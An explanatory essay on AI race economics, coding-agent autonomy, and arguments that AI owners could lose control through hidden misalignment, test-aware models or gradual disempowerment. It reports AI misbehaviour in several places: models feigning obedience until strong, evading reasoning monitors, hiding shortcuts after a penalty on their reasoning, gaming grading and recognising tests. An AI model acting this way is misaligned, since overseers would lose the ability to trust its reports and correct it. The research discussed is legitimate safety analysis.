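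Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 1. If A took every precaution, its score would be −0.2, and B could win with a safety level just under 0.7. If A cut its safety to 0.5, B could still win by cutting its own to just under 0.2. B gives up only when A's safety falls to 0.3, because B could then catch A only by dropping all precautions, which would make a disaster certain. A then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If A had been any more cautious, B would have won with an even more dangerous AI.

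Less hostility makes A safer. If enmity is 0.5, A can choose a safety level of 0.6. B gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it lets A win. To win, B would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would get it no more than 0.3. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1.

The table below shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

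| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. If nobody knows who is ahead, each of five teams has a one-in-five chance of winning, so four times out of five it gets nothing from its own precautions. This doesn't hold when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

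Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race also becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. Knowing that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gives a team a reason to take risks.

These results depend heavily on how bad the owners think losing is. At an enmity of 1, a company's owners regard a competitor's safe and successful AI as no better than a catastrophe. That is hard to believe of most shareholders, many of whom also own shares in the competitor. If enmity were 0.05, a lead of 0.05 would be enough for complete safety. High enmity is more plausible between hostile governments, or for a founder who believes that whoever comes first will rule everyone else.

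### Cheaper computing and closer rivals

Teams in that model start with a fixed level of skill. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), companies instead buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A company's chance of winning equals its share of all the companies' total performance. A disaster harms all of them, and in the main version of the model any company can cause one.

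When safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing spent on them, the odds that a company avoids causing a disaster are

*s* = *A*√*X* / *p*ᶿ

Here *X* is the computing it uses for safety, *p* is its performance, *A* is how productive safety work is, and θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance improves, which is in effect the size of the alignment tax.

Suppose the company has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of 9 to 1, and computing becomes so cheap that it buys four times as much for both performance and safety. Its performance and the value of its safety work both double. If θ is 2, doubling performance makes safety four times as hard, so the odds fall to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. If θ is 0.5, safety becomes about 1.4 times as hard, so the odds rise to 12.7 to 1, or 93%. Jensen and colleagues find that when companies are identical, cheaper computing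 lowers safety if θ is above 1. If safety and performance grow at different rates with computing, the threshold is the ratio of the two rates.

The effect of narrowing the gap between rivals also depends on θ. When θ is high, a subsidy that helps the weaker company catch up makes both companies cut corners on safety. Subsidising the stronger company is better because it then faces less pressure to do so. At the highest values tested, the best policy was to subsidise neither. When θ is low, both companies are willing to spend on safety, and a wider gap forces the weaker one to spend less.

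Subsidies for careful companies can backfire too. If one company is only somewhat more worried about safety than its competitor, giving it discounted computing can raise the total risk, because the competitor cuts back on safety to keep up. Cloud firms already offer such discounts, and the paper mentions Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. By the same reasoning, Amazon and Google could make AI more dangerous by giving Anthropic a moderately good deal, even if Anthropic is more careful than its competitors.

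Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of values, so the patterns are regularities and not theorems. The patterns also limit the argument from competition, because competition pushes owners away from control only to the extent that control reduces performance.

### Racing for a prize that is not worth winning

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

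They also find that AGI is worth having on average if the number of companies is below a critical value. With more companies than that, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

An invented example shows how competition can make it rational for a company to build AGI that it would otherwise not build. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of going well, which is worth 10 to the winner, and a 40% chance of a disaster that costs every company 20. Building it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, so a company with no competitors would stop. If four others are going ahead, a company that stays out still faces the disaster and expects −8. If it joins and has a one-in-five chance of winning, it expects 0.6 × 2 − 8 = −6.8. All five therefore race, although each would be better off if nobody did.

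According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work, this helps explain why some AI executives call for regulation while spending billions on the technology they warn about. They may be sincere, since a rule that applied to every company would free each one from the pressure to keep up. But an established company might also call for regulation to keep newcomers out, so the calls alone are not enough to establish the motive.

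Extra money always brings AGI sooner. When the number of companies in the race is below the critical number, extra money also lowers the risk of catastrophe, because the companies spend part of it on safety. Above that number, it raises the risk. A government that restricted everyone's computing could therefore make a race between two or three companies more dangerous.

Economists disagree about whether more competitors make the race more dangerous. Mattias Polborn, one of the three, had earlier found the opposite in *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025). In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes everyone less reckless. How reckless the race can become depends only on the most reckless competitor.

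In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI development, using an illustrative scenario with three laboratories. The scenario begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing laboratories reach the end in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

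In Gan's model, laboratories go too fast for two reasons: each wants to win the prize, and each bears only part of the risk it creates. Removing the contest for the prize first eliminates over 90% of the difference in risk. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. But Gan took the 18-month and 75% figures from another group's scenario, and he set the strength of competition so that laboratories would choose that speed. The model is therefore better evidence about what a rule might change than about how hard companies are competing now.

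### Systems that advise and systems that act

Owners could try to keep control by selling AI that only gives advice. In 2011 and 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool" AI that would work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes, shows the best one and leaves the driving to a person. The writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that tools would lose to agents.

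One reason owners may give up control is that people are slow. Suppose a job takes ten hours, nine for the AI and one for the person who checks its work. Removing the person saves 10% of the time. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the job takes 1.9 hours, and removing the person saves more than half. The faster the AI becomes, the larger the share of the time that supervision takes. At some point the person may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, Gwern dates this change to around 2007, when human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

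The other reason to choose agents is that they should become more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, run its own experiments and look things up will learn more efficiently than one that passively receives information. An agent can also decline to act, so in principle it can do anything a tool can.

Large language models complicate the second argument, because they gained much of their ability by predicting existing text, not by taking actions. But Gwern points out that GPT-3, an early model trained this way, was already good at imitating agents. So training a model only to predict does not guarantee that it will remain an adviser.

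Gwern accepts that laws, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but predicts that the pressure towards agents will never go away and that buyers will prefer agents unless they are considerably worse.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the non-profit Future of Life Institute to campaign on AI risk, also expects competition to favour autonomous systems. In *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), he describes companies trying to capture a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual output by replacing human workers, and governments afraid that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage. In his account, each competitor believes that intelligence brings power and that it would be the best steward of that power.

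Aguirre thinks winning the race to AGI would not give owners the power they expect. He expects a system that is faster than its owners and beyond their understanding to end up making the decisions, so even the winner would lose control. In his view, the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. A very intelligent system for designing drugs or a general assistant under constant supervision lacks at least one of these, and he thinks such tools could provide most of what people want from AI.

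This gives owners a reason to stop only if they believe it, and those who don't would carry on. Aguirre therefore proposes that governments set legal limits on the computing used to train and run AI, and impose strict liability for harm from systems that combine all three properties. More limited systems would get protection from that liability, which would make controllable AI cheaper to sell.

### How much autonomy users give coding agents

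Programmers now choose how closely to supervise an agent, so their behaviour is a test of Gwern's prediction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with Claude, including its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%.

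The same experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Instead of approving actions in advance, they watched and stepped in. Anthropic interprets the interruptions as active supervision, which seems reasonable, though users may also have interrupted only because Claude was slow.

The 99.9th percentile length of uninterrupted runs also nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling back somewhat. The increase was smooth and did not jump when Anthropic released new models, so users were probably giving Claude more freedom as they came to trust it. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

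Most use was still fairly cautious. The typical run lasted about 45 seconds. Among customers who build their own products on Claude, about 80% of the agents' actions had some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic could not check whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later.

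Anthropic has since changed the default on most plans so that, from 14 August 2026, Claude Code no longer asks users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that a second AI system, a classifier, checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic made the change partly because users did not want interruptions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), on Claude's website, gives almost the same explanation as Gwern, that human review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

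The approvals that users gave up had not protected them much. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, describes a test in which 1,053 paid developers each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. A classifier that caught a quarter of such commands would have stopped more of them, so users may have gained both speed and safety. But they now depend on a classifier to supervise the model, and on the company that makes both.

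Programmers who use other companies' agents behave similarly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a study by OpenAI and Duke University, which found that users of OpenAI's Codex were handing over tasks lasting several hours and running several agents at once. In a study of 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions, only 7.6% of users just chatted with the system, according to *87% Agent, 13% Human* (Vaughan, 2026). Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 changes that agents made to significant software projects in May and June 2026 and found that 44% were added without a human reviewer. That sample is small, and the unreviewed share ranged from 12.5% for Cursor's agent to 67% for Claude Code.

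Gwern's prediction about users has held up well in programming. The evidence for Aguirre's larger fear is weaker, because mistakes in delegated work are unusually easy to catch and reverse in programming. Programmers can test the code and restore an earlier version, but a hospital cannot undo a wrong dose. These studies also don't isolate the effect of competition. A programmer with no rivals would also get tired of approving every step.

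### A leader with time to spare

A company that is far enough ahead can prioritize safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader chooses complete safety once its lead is at least as large as the enmity between the teams. Jensen and colleagues similarly find that a large enough subsidy for a single company can make a disaster almost arbitrarily unlikely, because its competitors can no longer threaten it. They also cite a model by Stafford and Trager in which the leader gives a laggard some of its technology in exchange for dropping out of the race. This bargain fails if the laggard is too close behind.

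This reply applies only narrowly when several companies release similar models within months of one another. The result about subsidies also assumes that the prize is fixed, but owners who earn more every month by having better AI have a reason to hurry even with no competitor behind them. The safest race by this measure could also produce the most dangerous winner, because a company with an unassailable lead is what people who worry about AI-enabled coups want to prevent.

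### Whether a shared disaster stops the race

If a disaster would ruin every company, the leading company has a selfish reason to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any time. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and the companies risk disaster only while the more capable one is ahead of that research.

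Suppose developing at full speed raises a company's profits by 20% a year, while a rival at full speed lowers them by 10%. Safety research can keep up with half of full speed, and the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. If both companies slow to a safe pace, each gives up five percentage points of growth. A leader that slows alone gives up ten. The model then has three cases:

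- If the risk is below 5% a year, permanent restraint cannot last, because racing pays better.
- Between 5% and 10%, both racing and restraint are stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.
- Above 10%, restraint is stable but a permanent race is not, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

In the middle case, the companies are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would hold back if it trusted the other to do so. The online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* also rejects the comparison, and lets readers enter their own estimates of the risk of doom.

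The threat of shared disaster restrains companies here but not in the five-company example because each company's decision has more effect on the danger when there are only two. If the leader of two pauses, the danger falls until the other catches up, but if one company in five drops out, the other four keep the danger where it was. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the pessimistic view that fear of coming second leads competitors to bypass their own safeguards.

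In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader whose safety research has fallen far behind races forever, because waiting for it to catch up would mean giving up too much. Restraint is therefore least likely when it is most needed. The companies in the model know the risk, whereas real owners' estimates of it differ by far more than the gap between 5% and 10% a year. An owner who believed the risk was 1% would race, and a more worried rival would have to decide how to respond.

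### Selling control to customers

Competition can favour control if customers want it. Jensen and colleagues allow for this in their model by letting θ be zero or negative, so that better performance does not make safety harder and may even make it easier. Their example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. Replit's response to a deleted database, described earlier, is an example from software.

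*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that fierce competition will lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accidents, partly because the same work often improves the product. It does not predict this for catastrophic risks, and cites reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers rarely learn that a supplier has skipped such a test, so competition may improve control over everyday mistakes while weakening precautions against catastrophic ones.

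### Agreements between rivals

If every owner would prefer a slower race, they could agree on one. AI executives proposed versions of this in 2026, though agreements between competitors can raise antitrust problems. A company can also slow down before its rivals do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, however, rivals slow down only partly, and the result is much less safe than under a rule that binds everyone.

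Companies could instead agree to make losing the race less damaging. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the race model of Armstrong and colleagues with a pledge to share very large profits. Sharing narrows the difference between winning and losing, much as lower enmity does. Companies in the model often have good reason to sign, and do not want to back out after learning who is ahead. Gan considers a more radical form of sharing, where every laboratory publishes its discoveries immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, so all would slow to the pace set by a common rule. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, and their findings also reach foreign competitors.

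Agreement between countries is harder, but some people doubt that a race stands in its way. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the United States and China are not really in an AI race, and that the race would not be worth running even if they were.

Any such deal requires companies to know what their rivals are doing, even though such knowledge makes a race more dangerous in the older model. The results differ because teams in the older model choose their precautions once and cannot react, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model a company that sees its rival speed up can do the same. The prospect of that response keeps both companies slow. Secrecy weakens this threat, and AI companies have internal models that nobody outside has seen. When the risk is in the middle range, restraint can survive only if new models become public before a company can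 build a worthwhile lead in secret.

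## The case that owners will lose control or give it away, whatever they prefer

A general preference for obedient systems may not be enough to keep owners in charge, though the arguments about profit, power and competition mostly assume that owners who choose control will get it. Owners may believe they control a system when they don't. They may also keep their shares and votes while machines take over the decisions that matter, and a few might hand over control because they think AI would do better.

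### Owners who are wrong about being in control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that nobody could use today's methods to control a machine much more intelligent than people, not even the company that built it. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system behaves well. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour, and nobody can yet interpret the numbers well enough to tell which goal a system has.

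They compare this with human evolution. A taste for sweetness helped our ancestors find energy. Someone watching them might have concluded that they wanted energy, but their descendants invented sweeteners with almost no calories. Similarly, a model whose goal seems to be helping its users might have a different goal that merely coincided with helping them during training.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an owner who notices the mistake can correct it only while the system is too weak to resist. Nobody has ever seen how a machine behaves once it is strong enough to take over. If the first such system understands this, it has a reason to act obediently until it is that strong, and its owner would see a controllable product until then.

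This argument is hard to test because, if it is right, a dangerous system and a safe one could behave alike for a long time. It is most convincing if machines become powerful suddenly. If they improve gradually and make many visible mistakes, owners have a better chance to learn, provided they are willing to slow down when they see a problem.

Anthony Aguirre expects the winner of an AI race to lose control too. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he says control would require people to be able to understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He thinks they could not do this with a superintelligent system, partly because it would be faster and better at strategy than they are.

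Even a system that did not resist control could be too fast to direct. If it worked 50 times as fast as its owner, it would do ten weeks of the owner's work in one eight-hour day. The owner could make it wait for approval, which would waste most of its speed, or rely on the system's own summaries of its work.

Company directors already rely on auditors to help them supervise businesses they understand only in outline, and AI could do some of the auditing. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wants people to stay in charge by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping well-aligned systems ahead of badly aligned ones, according to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*. But Barak thinks this will fail on the current path. It would require capping the pace of progress, and he does not know a good way to do that.

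Some influential people at AI companies are also worried. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote in September that experts were, or soon would be, unable to guarantee that the most advanced systems would not do dangerous and unpredictable things. He asked whether he should envy another country for being quicker to build machines that it can't control either, as Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026) reported.

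Paul Christiano sits on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He hopes people will do better than that. Ball and Christiano were giving their own views, not OpenAI's.

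### What a passed test tells an owner

Owners rely on tests to find out whether they are in control. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is badly misaligned with their intentions, and that a well-aligned model always passes the safety tests. If a misaligned model passes 20% of the time, a pass lowers the owner's estimate to about 2%. If a misaligned model can recognise tests and passes 90% of the time, the estimate falls only to about 9%. The owner sees a pass in both cases, so the result means little unless they know how often models recognise tests.

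Models are getting better at recognizing when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, found that the model showed more signs of knowing it was in a test than its predecessor did. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Google's Gemini 4 Argon shows much more awareness of tests than earlier Gemini models, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, though how much this affects its results is unclear. In one case, Argon reasoned that if it hijacked a piece of software, "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". It decided not to, but this is reassuring only if it would make the same decision when it didn't expect researchers to report its behavior.

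Developers can also hide a problem by accident while trying to fix it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts it discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

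Anyone who had read only the model's reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked very well. Google found the problem because it had another way to detect shortcuts, and it cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what models write while reasoning. Christiano describes the same pattern more generally, saying that models in training seek high scores and sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating.

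Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models up to 15 July, is the most thorough public attempt by an owner to show that it is in control. The report argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring would probably catch much of what did go wrong. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as they grow.

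In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

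The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. METR had much more access for a later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which looked at the risk from AI automating research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning.

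If METR is right, much of the safety of Anthropic's owners comes from the limits of what their models can do. That safety would shrink as the models improved, even if alignment training and monitoring stayed as good as they are now. An owner who took a clean record as proof of control would be most mistaken about the newest and most capable system.

This evidence suggests that an owner who was losing control of its models might find out late. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes Anthropic's statement that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The evidence does not show that a company has already lost control without noticing. Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

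### What happened to the landed aristocracy

An owner who avoids all these mistakes could still lose power slowly and legally. The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that ownership would keep people in charge, even if they started out owning everything and nobody ever used force. His doubt challenges a common expectation that humanity will live comfortably on the profits of an AI economy because people will own the machines.

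He draws a comparison with European landowners before the Industrial Revolution, who held most of the capital, as land, and dominated politics. Industry needed enormous investment in canals, railways and factories, so people who already had money seemed well placed to own it. Within one or two centuries, the aristocracy was at best a minor force in the countries that industrialised, many of which had no violent revolution.

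Millidge gives five reasons and expects each to apply to AI. The most basic is that the valuable kind of capital changed. Factories earned more than fields and could expand much faster, so someone who started with a loan and one mill could eventually become richer than the owner of a great estate. Today's equivalents of land might be office buildings or shares in established companies, while the future equivalent of the mill might be computing power, AI systems or something nobody has thought of yet.

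Buying a little of everything may not protect owners, because growth tends to concentrate in new businesses and index funds mostly hold established ones. Some of the best new businesses also need little outside money, so most investors never get a chance to buy in.

His third reason is that owners of something essential rarely know how much they could charge for it. Under feudalism, a landlord knew roughly what a field would yield and could take almost all of the surplus as rent. Suppose a field is worth 100 a year as farmland and a manufacturer offers 120. The factory will make 1,000 before rent. A landlord who knew this might hold out for far more, but one who understands only farming accepts 120, and the manufacturer keeps 880. Competition from other landlords also keeps the rent down. Millidge thinks AI agents could build up wealth in the same way, because they would understand the new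 economy better than people would.

### How quickly a small leak adds up

The fourth reason is that small losses compound. If the original owners lose 1% of their wealth to newcomers in each round of growth, and nothing flows back, their share of the economy is 0.99 after one round and 0.99² after two. After 69 rounds it is about half, and after 229 rounds about a tenth.

The result depends heavily on whether the leak is 1% of everything the owners have, as in Millidge's version, or only 1% of each round's profits, which is much less. The table assumes that both groups earn the same return and reinvest all of it.

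| What the original owners lose each round | Growth per round | Rounds until they own half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of their wealth | Any | 69 |
| 1% of their profits | 5% | About 1,455 |
| 1% of their profits | 100% | About 138 |
| 50% of their profits | 5% | About 29 |

If a round lasted a year and the economy grew by 5%, a 1% leak of profits would hardly matter to anyone alive today. Faster growth shortens the time owners take to lose their majority, as Millidge expects, because newcomers get a share of a larger addition to the economy. He also thinks the real leak is far bigger than 1%, since established owners today probably capture less than half of the value. The last row of the table is closer to his estimate, and it implies that owners could lose their majority within a generation.

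Owners can lose half of the economy and still become richer. If the economy grows 5% a round, it is about 29 times as large after 69 rounds, so owners who hold half of it are about 14 times as rich as when they started. Millidge makes a similar point about the aristocracy. Many of its descendants now live better than a medieval lord did, with modern medicine and easy travel, but they no longer run the country.

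Critics of the comparison point out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. That is partly because people count the families that survived. The French royal family, the Qing dynasty and the Ottoman sultans did much worse, and often lost their property because they lost political power.

### Shareholders and the machines that run their companies

Millidge's last reason is that investors already have little control over the companies they own, because the managers who run them day to day know far more and care more about each decision. A fund with shares in hundreds of companies may pay almost no attention to any one of them, and can usually only stop the worst abuses. If AI systems ran the companies, they would have a bigger advantage over shareholders in knowledge and speed than any human manager has. This is the gap between formal and real authority again, and people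 could lose most of their practical power while still legally owning nearly everything.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this argument from companies to all of society. Economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. Firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even people without a vote could withhold their work or money when they were unhappy. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions lose a reason to look after them.

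Kulveit and colleagues do not assume that any AI system seeks power or disobeys. A company replaces its staff with AI to save money, and a ministry automates its benefits office to save time. Each decision may be sensible on its own. The resulting losses of control reinforce each other. Citizens might normally ask the government to restrain companies, but a government that collects most of its revenue from data centres has less reason to listen to voters and more reason to please the companies. Money from the automated economy can also pay for media that persuade people nothing is wrong.

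Ball makes a similar argument about governments in *These Parchment Barriers*. Like the researchers who worry about AI-enabled coups, he thinks that rulers whose machines do the policing and earn the revenue may no longer need to bargain with the public. Constitutions and laws would remain, but the people they protect would have less power to enforce them.

OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a lecture at Harvard, describes how owners would come to give up control. In its hypothetical example, a company's AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and make products better than any competitor that still uses people. If human involvement only slows the company down, its managers and owners have a strong reason to "take their hands off the wheel". If this happens everywhere, the market may come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people.

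One objection is that helpful AI would warn people about this loss of control. If every citizen had a loyal and very intelligent adviser, the public might defend its interests better than it does now. The advice would be most useful where people could act on it together by passing a law. It would help a single company much less, because the first company to bring back human managers might lose money.

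The historical evidence is also mixed. Governments that live on oil revenue are often unresponsive to their citizens, but Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. So a government can listen to its citizens for reasons other than depending on their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* identifies a plausible way for owners and everyone else to lose power, but nobody has yet measured how fast it is happening or shown that institutions cannot stop it.

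### Why capital might become more powerful

Some writers draw the opposite conclusion about owners. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), the blogger L Rudolf L argued that rich people currently have trouble hiring talent, because they often cannot tell who is good and many of the best people want something other than money. AI would remove this obstacle, because anyone with enough money could have a million copies of a brilliant worker. Rich people could then turn their wealth into results more directly, while people without wealth would lose their main way to catch up, which is to be unusually good at a job.

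The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reach a similar conclusion in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). Production now takes both machines and workers. A bakery with ten bakers gains little from its fiftieth oven, so the return on capital falls as people accumulate more of it, and much of the benefit goes to workers. If robots could bake, the owner could buy them along with the ovens and keep expanding without hiring anyone. Almost all income would then go to capital. Trammell and Patel expect that those who start with the most, save the most and invest best would grow ever richer relative to everyone else, and they propose taxing capital across many countries to prevent this.

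They worry that ownership will last, whereas Millidge thinks it will not. The disagreement depends largely on whom the machines work for. Suppose aristocrats had owned 90% of Britain's capital in 1800, and 90% of its factory managers and engineers had been completely devoted to making them richer. The aristocrats would have known what a factory site was worth, found the best new businesses and trusted the people who ran them, so most of Millidge's mechanisms would not have worked.

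Owners would be in that position if their AI were competitive and reliably loyal, but not if they only thought it was loyal, so the argument about property depends partly on the earlier one about mistaken belief. AI systems cannot legally own anything today, which is a real barrier to their building wealth independently, but property rights protect owners only to the extent that courts and police enforce them. The many people who owned nothing would also have reason to vote for a different system.

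Millidge himself sees a reason for optimism, because companies have little direct economic incentive to build fully independent agents. A company wants software that makes it money, and it gains nothing if the software starts working for itself. He expects such agents to come from mistakes, from people who want to do harm, or from a slow increase in autonomy as each step proves profitable. Rules that required human involvement could block the last route, and he thinks AI agents with short-term tasks are relatively safe.

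That distinction may be hard to maintain, because an employee who can manage a project for years is worth more than one who needs new instructions every afternoon, and buyers will want AI with the same ability. But a long project does not require independence, and a system that stays on its owner's task for a year could be easier to control than one that often strays from it. Millidge still thinks that some capable systems will eventually escape human direction. He hopes that rules can delay this until people can merge with machines, though that seems difficult.

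### The dispute over handing over control

Some people think humanity should deliberately give AI authority. On 25 November 2026, Axios cited people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions who described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*).

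The reasoning resembles a familiar argument for self-driving cars. If AI drives more safely than people, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths, and the same might eventually be true of insisting on human control in medicine or disaster prevention. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had often called for human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

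Leaders of rival companies had already criticised the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He said that losing all control over the future in exchange for curing cancer was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*.

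Amodei answered the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit published in full. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and wrote that "turning over governance to AI is a bad idea". People have defended autocracy since ancient times by claiming that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but thinks that legitimacy and self-determination matter more than efficiency anyway, and he applies the same argument to government by AI.

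He distinguished this from letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole program. His view of such automation was "mixed". It could save many lives, but he thought it might make sense to slow or stop some uses that put people out of work, and to limit how independently AI builds its own successors. He accused some rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they repeated slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed.

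The public record mostly supports Amodei's account of his own views. Mowshowitz found his denial consistent with his earlier statements and called the Axios framing uncharitable at best, since anyone who uses a coding agent gives AI some power to decide. The closest thing to contrary evidence was an Anthropic slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz dates it to 2023 and doubts that the company fully approved it. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has also rejected the idea of a handover, so the employees Axios described do not speak for everyone there.

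Amodei's earlier remarks do show that he would delegate a great deal to AI. In a New York Times interview in February, he said he would want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research groups and give orders to people. These remarks are about medicine, safety and science, and are compatible with elected governments.

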